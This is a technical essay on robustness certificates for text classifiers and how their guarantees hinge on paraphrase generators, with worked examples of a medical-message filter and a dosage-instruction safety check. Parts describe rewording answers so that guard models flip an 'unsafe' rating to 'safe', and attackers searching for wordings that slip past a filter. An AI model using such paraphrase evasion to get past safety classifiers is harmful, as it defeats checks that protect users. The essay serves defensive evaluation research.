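# Paraphrase generators on unfamiliar text, and the robustness certificates that depend on them

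## Background: certificates for reworded text and the models that reword it

A robustness certificate for a text classifier guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer to an input and to every variant in a stated set. If the variants are rewordings, researchers have to define which texts count as rewordings of the input. No formula does this well, so some researchers use a paraphrase generator, a model that rewords text. The guarantee then depends on the generator as well as the classifier, and generators handle some texts much better than others.

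A chatbot operator who does not want the chatbot to give medical advice can use a small classifier to screen incoming messages. The classifier labels each message medical or non-medical, and the chatbot answers only the non-medical ones. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied such a classifier using 2,917 medical and non-medical questions from a dataset built on Reddit posts. One of their examples of a risky message is "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" The classifier should also label a reworded version, such as "ok to drink on these pain pills?", as medical.

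Rewording an answer can change how a safety filter rates it. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models, which screen a chatbot's answers for harmful content. They had a language model paraphrase each answer and then discard any paraphrase it judged to have changed the meaning. Among answers that a guard model had confidently rated unsafe, between 36 and 75 percent had at least one paraphrase that flipped the rating, compared with fewer than 1 percent of answers confidently rated safe. The more common flip, from unsafe to safe, is the one an attacker wants. But the model that wrote and checked the paraphrases was small, so some flips may be correct responses to a changed meaning.

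### The basic terms

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) defines the term roughly this way for text. For the medical filter, an adversarial example would be a rewording of the painkiller question that the filter lets through, although any nurse would recognise it as medical.

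A threat model specifies what the attacker may do, including which changes to an input x are allowed. The inputs that these changes can produce form the perturbation set, S(x). Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, define it informally as the set of examples that people consider equivalent to x. An attack searches S(x) for the input on which the classifier does worst.

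A certificate rules out a successful search for a rewording in S(x) that changes the classifier's label. In its strict form, it is a proof that h(t) = h(x) for every text t in S(x), where h is the classifier. Looser forms replace the proof with a statistical bound at a stated confidence. The label h(x) does not have to be correct, so a filter that labels the painkiller question non-medical in every wording would also earn a certificate. The guarantee covers only texts in S(x), so it depends heavily on who defined that set and how.

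### Three kinds of certificate

The strictest certificate is a proof that covers a whole set. Classifiers work on numbers, so a program first turns each text into a vector, its embedding. The verifier then takes a region of vectors, such as a box that fixes a lowest and a highest value for each coordinate, and computes layer by layer the range of values each neuron can take. If the score for "medical" stays above the score for "non-medical" across the whole final range, every text whose embedding lies in the box gets the same label, including texts that nobody thought to list. This method, interval bound propagation, is fast, but the ranges widen with each layer, so the verifier can fail to prove things that are true. Exact solvers avoid this problem but need more computation. Casadio and colleagues ran an exact solver and an approximate verifier on classifiers of roughly 10,000 parameters.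 Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, note that such proofs do not scale to modern language models and require the model's internal parameters, which the makers of proprietary models do not release.

Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier's single answer with a majority vote. The system makes many random variants of the incoming message, classifies each one and returns the most common label. In *SAFER* (2020), a smoothing method for text, the variants come from swapping words for synonyms. Two slightly different messages produce mostly the same variants, so their vote shares must be close, and a large enough majority for one message guarantees the same label for messages near it. This guarantee applies to the vote, not to the underlying classifier. It also holds only with a stated confidence, because the system estimates the size of the majority from a sample. The text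 methods that Casadio and colleagues survey use samples of between 5,000 and about 30,000 variants. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual requirement at tens to hundreds of thousands per input, but still calls smoothing the most scalable method of certification.

A statistical bound over sampled inputs requires less. In the method Chaudhary and colleagues describe, a tester draws N prompts independently from one distribution, counts the k prompts on which the system behaves as desired, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for an unknown proportion. If the tester draws 300 paraphrases of the painkiller question and the filter catches all of them, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 1 percent. The tester needs no access to the model's internals, so the method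 works on a commercial model available only through an interface. But with a failure rate of just under 1 percent, some wording may still get through, and an attacker can search for it.

Certificates can also be based on samples of users' messages instead of rewordings of one message. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, bound the share of attacks that a message-screening model will miss, provided that future attacks come from the same distribution as the calibration data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) falls between the two approaches, with a guarantee that covers every permitted change to a message but limits the rate of wrong approvals only on average over messages. The paper states that the guarantee is not conditional on any particular input or subpopulation. The rate of wrong approvals can therefore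 be high for a rare type of message even when the average is low.

### Why a trained model ends up defining the set

For images, a standard formula is S(x) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}, the set of all images that differ from x by a change δ no larger than ε. When ε is small enough, a person sees no difference, so this set is a fair stand-in for the images that look the same as x.

The nearest equivalent for text is a list of permitted synonyms for each word, with S(x) as every sentence that the lists can make. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, show that this set captures few of the ways to reword a sentence. Substitution can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice" but never into "an enjoyable thriller". The lists can also include words that change the meaning. Many of them come from word embeddings, which place words close together when they occur in similar contexts,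 as "good" and "bad" do.

Better lists would not solve this problem. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as two pieces of text, from phrases to whole documents, that mean the same thing even if their wording and grammar differ. Some of his examples are hard to judge from wording alone. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but share no words. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" mean the same thing only if the club was a nightclub, which neither sentence establishes. A formula over the words of a sentence cannot account for that kind of fact. Casadio and colleagues concede that a precise definition of semantic similarity may not be tractable.

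Wong and Kolter's way out, which they developed on images, was to learn the set from examples. They collected pairs in which one item is a changed version of the other, such as photographs of one scene under different lighting, and trained a generator g to make changes of the same sort. Their definition of a learned perturbation set is:

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

Here x is the input, and z is a list of numbers called the latent code. The generator g takes z and x and returns one altered version of x. The colon means "such that", ‖z‖ is the length of z (in Wong and Kolter's experiments, the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and ε is the greatest length allowed. So S(x) is the set of everything g can produce from x using codes no longer than ε. Wong and Kolter also prove that a well-trained generator of the type they use will approximate the real changes in its data. But nothing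 in the formula requires g's outputs to be equivalent to x. Equivalence enters only through the training pairs, so whether it holds for a new input depends on how well g generalizes from them.

Some paraphrase models fit the formula directly. *SMCLM* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and Poświata, 2025) reviews several that encode a sentence as a latent code and decode samples from the latent space into candidate paraphrases. A language model prompted to paraphrase has no such code to vary. Its outputs vary because it draws each next word at random from a probability distribution, and these draws play the role of z. But there is no natural ε. Unless someone truncates the distribution, almost every word has some tiny chance at each step, so the set of all possible outputs would include nearly any text.

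Researchers therefore limit the set in other ways. Casadio and colleagues used the prompt "Rephrase this sentence 5 times". *Inv-Entropy* (2025), a method for measuring a model's uncertainty, uses nine paraphrases plus the original. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which trains a detector of machine-written text, keeps only paraphrases whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the original's (1 means they point in the same direction). Lower thresholds let in rewrites that changed the meaning, and higher ones removed useful variety. Pinneri and Louizos used a judging model instead of a numerical threshold. Each choice gives a different S(x), so a certificate means little without the model, prompt, sampling settings and filter used.

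That threshold trades off coverage against validity. Coverage is the share of a text's real rewordings that its perturbation set contains, exactly or closely. Validity is the share of the set that keeps the meaning of the input, and it depends partly on the task. For example, Casadio and colleagues got "How many years will I be contagious?" from "How long will I be contagious?", which changes the meaning. The change is harmless for a filter that only separates medical from non-medical messages, but a classifier that sorts patients by urgency might have good reason to treat the two questions differently.

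### Where paraphrases come from

The oldest neural generators are trained on sentence pairs that people have marked as equivalent, such as duplicate questions from Quora. The model is given one sentence of a pair and trained to generate the other. Such pairs are expensive to collect, and *ParaAMR* (2023) describes most existing collections as limited in scale. Perełkiewicz and colleagues write that the coverage of the training data limits the quality of these models, and they list paraphrasing in a domain different from the training data as one of the models' weaknesses.

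Translation gets around the shortage. In back-translation, a system translates a sentence into another language and back again, and the small differences this introduces make the result a paraphrase. Translation can also produce training data. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018) trains its paraphraser on ParaNMT-50M, a corpus of more than 50 million paraphrases made by translating Czech text into English. A generator trained on such a corpus picks up the translation system's patterns. According to *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models* (2020), the performance of such generators depends mainly on the translation system that produced the data.

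The newest way to paraphrase text is to ask a general-purpose language model. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, compared this method with back-translation on short Reddit comments. They used cosine similarity to measure how close the result stayed to the original in meaning, and Jaccard dissimilarity (the share of words across both texts that appear in only one) to measure how much the wording changed.

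| Method | Similarity in meaning | Share of words that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation with DeepL, a commercial translator | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Back-translation with MarianMT, a family of open translation models | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4, asked for paraphrases | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.82 |

DeepL stayed close to the original wording, so a perturbation set built on it probably has good validity and modest coverage. GPT-4 departed further from the original, but an embedding model gives lower similarity scores to both bold paraphrase and drift in meaning, so we can't tell from the scores how much of each there was. The gap between the translators is at least as large as the gap between the methods. Prompted models also differ from one another. *Beyond a Single Reference* (2026) found wide variation in paraphrase quality, with GPT-4o far ahead of the other models tested. These models are now old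 and current ones should do better, though not necessarily equally well on every kind of text.

An input is in-domain for a generator if it resembles the text the generator was trained or tested on, and out-of-domain if it does not. The translator behind ParaNMT-50M was trained on web pages, a large Czech–English corpus, proceedings of the European Parliament and news commentary, so a sentence from an opinion column is in-domain for it. Casadio and colleagues quote a query from their medical data, "peritonsillar abscess drainage aftercare.. please help", that is far out-of-domain because of its surgical term, missing verb and stray punctuation. They remark that rephrasing it is not trivial. It is much harder to say what a general-purpose model's training text lacked, so the text it was tested on matters more. For example, good scores on Reddit comments are evidence of how well the model paraphrases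 Reddit comments, but not of how well it paraphrases other kinds of text.

Suppose the abscess query reaches the filter, the generator returns five texts, and a verifier proves that all five get the label "medical". The proof is correct even if the texts are near copies of the query or questions about some other throat complaint. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) makes this dependence on the generator explicit for image classifiers, in a lemma stating that certification through a generator is sound if and only if both the verifier and the set of latent codes are sound. The same limit applies to language model research that involves no proofs. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts and found no reliable shift in the behaviour of four models, but added that the result "does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no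 effect". A certificate over a paraphrase generator covers only what g produces at x. It is therefore unclear what the certificate is worth at an input where g works badly, especially if an attacker can choose the input.

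## Perturbation sets that change from input to input

If a generator returns varied paraphrases of a question about headaches but near copies of a question about a rare operation, a certificate covers a much wider range of rewordings for the first question than for the second. Threat models for images usually avoid this problem because they allow the same changes to every input.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, provide notation that makes the difference exact. Their threat function d(x, δ) rates how much a change δ threatens the true label of an input x. With a threshold ε, the allowed changes at x are:

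Δ(x) = {δ : d(x, δ) ≤ ε}

The perturbation set S(x) consists of x + δ for every δ in Δ(x). A threat model is input-dependent, a property called locality, if the size or shape of Δ(x) varies with x. A norm ball lacks this property because its threat function, d(x, δ) = ‖δ‖, does not involve x, so S(x) is the same ball centered at each input.

One text can't be subtracted from another, so a change to a text has to be described as an instruction, such as "replace the third word". The same instruction can produce very different sets for different inputs. Suppose it allows up to two substitutions from synonym lists. A ten-word message in which every word has four listed synonyms gives 761 texts, counting the original. If only one of the ten words has listed synonyms, again four, as might happen with surgical vocabulary, the set has five texts. Word-substitution sets therefore already depend on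 the input, but anyone can work them out from the lists without running a model.

### Dependence that a designer chooses

Muthukumar and colleagues wanted the allowed changes to vary, because a norm treats harmless and harmful changes alike. Heavy noise can leave a picture of a rose hip recognisable, while a different change of the same size turns it into a picture of something else. They call a direction u unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. The threat of a change δ is then the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of:

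max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / b(x, u)

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the input along u, and b(x, u) is the distance along u at which the true label first changes. They prove that no change rated 1 or less alters the true label, so stability up to that threshold never forces a classifier to give a wrong answer.

Nobody knows the true boundary, so the method estimates it from training data. For an image of one class, it takes 50 representative images from each other class, treats the direction towards each one as unsafe, and puts the boundary halfway to each one. In tests on ImageNet photographs with 30 kinds of corruption at five severities, a single threshold on the resulting threat function could admit most of the corruptions and still exclude changes that turned one image into an image of another class. No threshold on the largest pixel change could do both.

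The designer can also use a mask to restrict the threat function to the part of the image that matters. In one example, masking everything but the object lowered the rating of a background change from 1.4 to 0 and raised the rating of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. With a threshold of 1, the mask reverses both decisions about whether to allow the change. These choices also affect how robust a classifier appears. One model, XCiT-L12, kept the right answer on 4 percent of images under a plain norm limit and on 17 percent when changes also had to pass the new rating. But every choice (the 50 images, the halfway point, the mask) is explicit in the formula, so a critic can dispute it.

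For text, a designer can write out the set. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) has the deployer declare a finite family of paraphrases for each input. The certificate covers that family and lists the paraphraser's faithfulness as an assumption. Adding paraphrases can only weaken the stated bound, so an auditor who thinks the family is too small can safely extend it. In Koomullil's experiments, however, GPT-5 wrote the families, so the designer chose the rule for generating each set but not the paraphrases in it.

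### Dependence that comes from a generator

The definition of a learned perturbation set appears to treat all inputs alike, since ε, its limit on the latent code, is one number. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, write out the version that Wong and Kolter used in practice:

S(x) = {g(μ(x) + zσ(x), x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

A trained network takes x and outputs μ(x) and σ(x), its prediction of where the codes for typical changes lie and how widely they spread. Wu and colleagues point out that σ(x) scales the limit, so the same ε allows a wider range of codes at some inputs than at others, and with some generators than with others. The generator g also makes the set depend on the input, because different codes might produce hundreds of distinct outputs at one input and nearly all give the same output at another.

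Both σ(x) and the behavior of g at a particular x result from the training pairs and the training process, not from a designer's choice. There is no formula for which changes S(x) allows, so someone has to run the generator at x and look at the output to find out what S(x) contains.

The certified radius is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues trained a separate generator for each kind of change to handwritten digits and tried to certify a classifier on 100 digits. With the brightness generator, they succeeded on 99 digits at a latent radius of 0.1 and on 89 at 0.5. With the shear generator, which slants the digits, they succeeded on 76 at 0.1, 4 at 0.2 and none at 0.5. The radius alone doesn't show whether the classifier is worse at handling slant or whether a radius of 0.2 allows a much larger change in slant than in brightness.

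Some paraphrasers with a latent code share this design. In *A Deep Generative Framework for Paraphrase Generation* (2017), both the encoder and the decoder take the original sentence as an extra input. A later system, *Label Forensics* (2025), adds noise to a sentence's embedding, decodes the result into new sentences, and searches for the largest noise level at which the classifier usually keeps its label. This noise level, the sentence's radius, varies from sentence to sentence. A large radius could mean that the classifier is stable around that sentence or that the decoder largely ignores the noise there.

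A fixed filter on the generator's outputs, such as an embedding-similarity threshold of 0.85, does not make the sets uniform, because it can work differently on different inputs. Koomullil had GPT-5 write 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 short questions, and a panel of three language models checked them. By Koomullil's measure, the meaning-changing edits moved the embedding farther than the paraphrases did for only 30 percent of the questions with one embedding model and 20 percent with another. For 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens each, the figures were 100 and 98 percent.

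For most of the short questions, then, a threshold loose enough to admit every paraphrase would also admit at least one edit that changed the meaning. Koomullil argues that this happens because negating a short question or altering its date changes only one or two words, while a good paraphrase may restructure the whole question. The same threshold can therefore produce a valid set for one input and an invalid set for another.

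### Wong and Kolter's two properties

Wong and Kolter recognised that a learned set needs checking and defined two properties to check. Both concern a pair (x, x̃), where x̃ is a real altered version of x, such as the same street in fog.

The necessary subset property holds with error at most τ if S(x) contains some t with d(t, x̃) ≤ τ, where d is a distance such as squared error. The test is to search the allowed codes for the one whose output is closest to x̃. For text, this would check whether the set covers one known rewording.

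The sufficient likelihood property concerns how often random sampling produces real changes. Each code z drawn at random from the allowed region gives a normal distribution centred on g(z, x), and the property holds at level ℓ if the average density at x̃ over these draws is at least ℓ. This matters when training a classifier on random samples from the set, because a realistic change that requires rarely drawn codes would hardly ever appear in training.

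Neither property is much evidence of validity. A set containing every possible image would satisfy the necessary subset property with no error. Wong and Kolter concede that training does not limit how bad the worst output in the set can be. Their example is a function that is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike of height a and width 2/a². With a = 100, the peak is 100 while the average under a standard normal distribution is below 0.01. A generator can likewise be accurate on average but produce something absurd at a few codes. They also argue that a large worst-case distance is not always a fault, since rotating a digit changes many pixels without changing which digit it is.

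### The theorem and its assumption

The main theorem concerns one type of generator, the conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks. The encoder takes both x and x̃ and outputs a normal distribution over codes that should turn x into x̃. The prior network takes only x and outputs a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and spread σ(x). The decoder is g. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of x̃ and penalises differences between the two distributions. The penalty is needed because no x̃ is available to the encoder when the generator is in use, so S(x) uses the prior network's distribution instead.

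Assumption 1 states how well training has gone:

E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] ≥ R and KL ≤ ½ ΣKᵢ

The expectation is over codes z drawn from the encoder's distribution, and R is a lower bound on how well the decoder reconstructs x̃. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior network's, and each Kᵢ is an upper bound on that divergence in one latent dimension.

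Now choose a number α between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius of a ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution over the latent space. Theorem 1 says that some code z satisfies both:

‖(z − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖ ≤ Br + √(ΣKᵢ)

‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ −(2R + m log 2π) / (1 − α)

Here m is the number of values in an output, and B is a constant, at least 1, that grows with the largest Kᵢ. If the radius of S(x) is at least the right-hand side of the top line, S(x) contains an output within the stated error of x̃.

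The decoder's normal distribution has variance 1, so log p(x̃ | z, x) equals −½‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² − ½m log 2π. Substituting this into the assumption shows that the expected squared reconstruction error is at most E = −(2R + m log 2π), and the error bound becomes E/(1 − α). To prove the bound, suppose every code within distance r of the encoder's mean, measured in units of the encoder's spread, gave a squared error above E/(1 − α). Those codes have a total probability of 1 − α, so they alone would raise the average squared error above E, which contradicts the assumption.

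This argument finds a good code near the encoder's mean, but S(x) is defined by distance from the prior network's mean. The factor B accounts for the difference in spread between the two distributions, and √(ΣKᵢ) accounts for the distance between their means. If the distributions are identical, B is 1 and the radius is r.

This worked example uses a small generator that has two latent dimensions and outputs lists of ten numbers between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, r is about 1.18. The figures below are illustrative.

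| Quantity | Pair that the generator fits well | Pair that it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared reconstruction error, E | 0.05 | 5 |
| Error bound, E/(1 − α) | 0.1 | 10 |
| Kᵢ in each latent dimension | 0.1 | 4 |
| Radius bound, Br + √(ΣKᵢ) | 1.9 | 5.9 |

For the well-fitted pair, some output lies within a squared error of 0.1 of x̃, an average of 0.01 for each of the ten numbers. For the badly fitted pair, the bound of 10 guarantees nothing, because the squared error between two lists of ten numbers between 0 and 1 can never exceed 10. The radius is also a problem, because if the designer had set ε to 3, the code guaranteed by the theorem might lie outside S(x). A different α would not fix the guarantee, because a smaller one brings the error bound down towards 5 but never below it, and makes the radius larger.

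Both R and the Kᵢ describe one pair, but training improves an average over many pairs, which can be low even when one pair fits badly. If 99 pairs have an expected error of 0.05 and one has an error of 5, the average is just under 0.1. An average error of 0.1 shows only that at most 2 percent of pairs have an error of 5 or more, and only for pairs drawn from the same population. An attacker does not have to draw inputs from that population. The pairwise theorem therefore does not support the version that Wu and colleagues give when they restate it, in which a limit on the loss over the whole population gives small errors for any real pair. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this version. Wu and colleagues do acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may fail in practice.

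The bound is also hard to use in practice, because calculating R or the Kᵢ for a pair requires x̃. Nobody has collected real rewordings of a message that has just reached a chatbot, so nobody can calculate the bound for it. The theorem gives good reason to trust a generator on the kinds of input for which someone has test pairs, but it can't show whether a new message is one of those kinds.

The choice of ε also depends on known pairs. Wong and Kolter encode every pair in a validation set, measure how far each encoding lies from the prior network's mean, and use the largest distance as ε. They prefer a set that is too large, since one that is too small understates what an attacker can do. But a kind of input missing from the validation set doesn't influence ε, and its real changes may need a larger radius.

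### What the image experiments tested

In their main experiment, Wong and Kolter trained a generator on 12 corruptions of images from CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs. The corruptions included fog, snow, motion blur and heavy compression. On test images, the closest output in the set differed from the real corrupted image by an average squared error of 0.005 per value. The worst output their search found in each set had an average error of 0.17. The theorem's bound adds the errors up instead of averaging them, and 0.005 over the 3,072 values in an image comes to about 15, so a bound means little without the scale of the output.

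They then trained a classifier against worst-case outputs of the generator. It was right on 90.3 percent of images with the 12 familiar corruptions, and on 89.9 percent of images with three corruptions absent from training (Gaussian blur, spatter and oversaturated colour), which they label "OOD" for out-of-distribution. This is limited evidence that learned sets generalise, because it concerns unseen changes to familiar images. The classifier was also tested on the corrupted images directly, without the generator. The new corruptions were similar in kind to the old ones, since training had included four other types of blur.

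The classifiers with certificates, which used randomized smoothing with noise added to the latent code, were less accurate on the new corruptions than on familiar ones. Accuracy fell from 92.5 to 84.2 percent with the least noise, and from 84.7 to 65.0 percent with the most. An ordinary classifier scored 67.0 percent on the familiar corruptions and 68.1 percent on the new ones, so the new corruptions were not harder in themselves. The certificates also covered only part of the perturbation set. Half of the real corruptions had codes within a radius of 3.9, where the best smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 39.4 percent. Three quarters had codes within a radius of 10.2, where no image had a certificate.

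A perturbation set that comes from a generator also depends on how well g works when x itself is unfamiliar. The lighting experiment comes closer to testing this. Wong and Kolter tested the generator on 30 unseen scenes from a collection of about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The average error was 0.006, so the generator's lighting changes carried over to new rooms. But the 30 scenes came from the same collection as the training scenes, just as the CIFAR10 test images resembled the training images, so both tests used in-domain inputs.

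Wong and Kolter normally gave the generator the clean image as x. When they trained it on images that were already corrupted, the gap between the encoder's and the prior network's distributions grew from 69 to 183. They recommend using the clean image whenever it is available, but a filter has no clean version to use when an attacker has already altered the message it receives.

An exact verifier can help find a generator's faults because it returns a counterexample when a proof fails. Wu and colleagues suggest that a person inspect the counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator caused the failure. But a generator that produces too little variety makes proofs more likely to succeed, and a successful proof gives no counterexample to inspect. The check therefore tends to miss this fault, which leaves the certificate covering too little.

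### Which steps do not carry over to text

A text decoder assigns a probability to each possible next word, so R no longer translates into a squared distance between two outputs. The argument about averages still holds, because it works for any quantity that is never negative, and −log p(x̃ | z, x) is never negative when p is the probability of a text. If its average is 0.2 for some pair and α is again 0.5, some code within the radius gives at most 0.4, so the decoder produces exactly x̃ with a probability of at least e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. A decoder that always picks the most likely next word returns any text with a probability above one half, so x̃ is in the set. But if the average is 20, the guaranteed probability is only e^(−40), about 4 in a billion billion, and the set may contain nothing like x̃.

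Even this version needs a paraphraser, such as the 2017 one, with a normally distributed latent code and an encoder that can map a known rewording into the latent space. A language model prompted to paraphrase has neither, so it has no equivalent of the Kᵢ or the radius bound.

Approximate coverage is also less useful for text than for images. An image with a small squared error from x̃ looks like x̃, so approximate coverage is nearly as good as exact coverage. But the nearest text to "do not take this with alcohol" may be the same sentence without "not". Koomullil's short questions suggest that measuring distance between embeddings instead of words does not reliably fix this.

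The biggest loss in moving from images to text is continuity. In an image generator, a small change to the code usually makes a small change to the output, so checking a region of codes makes sense. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) try to recover something similar for text by building a separate continuous approximation around each text x. They explicitly do not claim that paraphrases form a smooth surface overall. Given a limit η on how far a paraphrase may move one embedding model's representation of x, they calculate how far it can move the classifier's representation. For small η, this distance is η√λ*(x). Because λ*(x) depends on x as well as on both models, the classifier's exposure varies between inputs even when η is fixed.

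Their experiments on a classifier of financial news show that the approximation describes only a small neighbourhood. When they centred it tightly on the real words, it broke down at limits far below the size of any genuine paraphrase. To test it at all, they had to use a blurred version of the text in which the actual word at each position had only about 42 percent of the weight.

Real systems check a finite list of paraphrases instead. If one of them flips the classifier's label, the classifier is vulnerable at that input. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if none does, the result covers only the texts on the list, unless every point in the neighbourhood lies close to one of them. Random sampling can achieve this in their continuous model, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which a text can vary. With 32 directions, which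 they use for most of their figures, and a spacing of one tenth of the neighbourhood's radius, it would take on the order of 10³² samples. The sampling result also doesn't apply to samplers that return discrete texts, as ordinary paraphrase generators do. Someone with five paraphrases of the abscess query would have to show directly that those five cover its neighbourhood, and do the same for the next query.

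## What each kind of paraphrase failure does to a certificate

Five paraphrases can fail to cover a text's neighbourhood because they are near copies of the text, mean something else, or are not paraphrases at all. These faults affect a certificate in different ways, and some make it easier to obtain.

A short dosage instruction can illustrate them all:

"Take 2.5 mg once a day. Do not drink alcohol, as it may make you drowsy."

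The instruction contains a number, a unit, a negation and a hedge ("may"), and a small edit to any of them can change its meaning. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot sends instructions for this drug, and a classifier labels each one safe or unsafe before it goes out. This instruction is safe, but 25 mg would be a dangerous overdose. A good paraphrase is "One 2.5 mg dose daily. Avoid alcohol, since it can cause drowsiness." Another good paraphrase could replace "2.5 mg" with "2,500 micrograms".

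Let M(x) be the set of texts that mean the same as x, including x itself. Then, counting only exact matches:

coverage = |S(x) ∩ M(x)| / |M(x)|

validity = |S(x) ∩ M(x)| / |S(x)|

The bars count texts, and ∩ gives the texts in both sets. Nobody can list M(x), so people can only estimate either number. A generator can have perfect validity but low coverage by returning only x, or perfect coverage but low validity by returning every possible text. Removing texts from S(x) never makes a true certificate false, because the classifier then has fewer texts to label consistently.

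### Copying and narrowness

A generator that copies returns x itself, perhaps with a comma moved. S(x) shrinks to {x}, and the certificate guarantees only that h(x) = h(x), which is true of every classifier, even one that labels texts by whether they have an odd number of letters. If a tester instead samples 300 "paraphrases" of the dosage instruction and all are copies, the upper limit on the failure rate is still just under 1 percent, even though the tester has classified one text 300 times.

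*Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models* reports that some pretrained models tend to copy because, at each step, most of the probability falls on the input's own words. Standard scores can reward this. On Quora questions, the unchanged input scored 30.4 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference paraphrase. A supervised paraphraser scored 22.3, and the paper's own model, which human judges preferred, scored 14.1. The paper therefore proposes a score that penalises copying:

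5 / (4/B + 1/(1 − s))

B is the output's similarity in meaning to the input, and s is its word overlap with the input, both between 0 and 1. A rewording with B = 0.9 and s = 0.3 scores 0.85, a near copy with B = 0.99 and s = 0.9 scores 0.36, and an exact copy scores 0.

Some pipelines copy the original sentence on purpose. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) audits language models with paraphrased test questions and keeps the original sentence if no paraphrase passes its checks. This is reasonable in an audit of average accuracy, because every question stays in the comparison. In certification, the same rule would count every generator failure as a pass.

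Narrowness is a milder fault. A narrow generator returns valid paraphrases, but only trivial ones, such as "once daily" for "once a day", and nothing like "just the one 2.5 mg a day, and no booze, you might get sleepy". A pass therefore shows only that the label survives small edits. When Chataigner and colleagues asked two language models for paraphrases without specifying a type, the results were mostly synonym swaps and more formal versions, with hardly any changes of preposition. Their rules for sorting the paraphrases by type produce many false positives, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

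A prompt can also narrow the set of paraphrases. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, told their paraphraser to preserve the meaning and avoid negations. Avoiding negations may prevent some accidental reversals of meaning, but it would also rule out every version of the dosage instruction that uses "do not" or "never".

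Both faults make a system look stable. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes scoring a language model on many wordings of each question, with separate figures for strict, average and best-case success. If the generator only copied the original question, all three figures would equal ordinary accuracy, and the model would appear perfectly consistent. The paper lists as a limitation that it covers only a finite set of paraphrases.

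### Drift

In drift, some paraphrases change the meaning. The dosage instruction might come back with "25 mg", with "2.5 g", or without "not". If the classifier correctly labels the 25 mg version unsafe, that correct label makes certification fail. If it labels that version safe, certification can pass, and the certificate then guarantees a wrong answer.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) calls the second case an invariance-based adversarial example, a change that alters the true label but not the classifier's answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) produced such examples for a certified classifier of handwritten digits. On 87 percent of test images, the classifier provably kept the correct label as long as no pixel changed by more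 than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they tried to alter images so that people would see a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60 percent of the images altered by a program and 12 percent of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it covered some images that people saw as other digits.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that, in general, building a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task. A perfect distance would always put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, so anyone who had it could classify a new input by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example. In the dosage instruction, deleting the decimal point creates an overdose, so the harmful edit can be the smallest one, as in Koomullil's short questions.

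Close similarity in meaning is not enough either. Casadio and colleagues also studied a classifier that detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. One message mentioned a computer that can feel emotions and asked, "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" The paraphrase ended "does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the two as highly similar, but changing "you" to "it" turned a question about the chatbot into a question about computers.

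Measures against copying can increase drift. In *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, when the model writes a word from the input, the algorithm blocks the word that came next in the input. The block lasts one step and applies to about half of the pairs of neighbouring words in the input. After "2.5" it might block "mg", so the model has to write "milligrams" or a different unit. After "do" it might block "not". The method then searches for probable sentences, which removes some bad candidates, but a sentence with the wrong unit can be just as fluent as the correct one.

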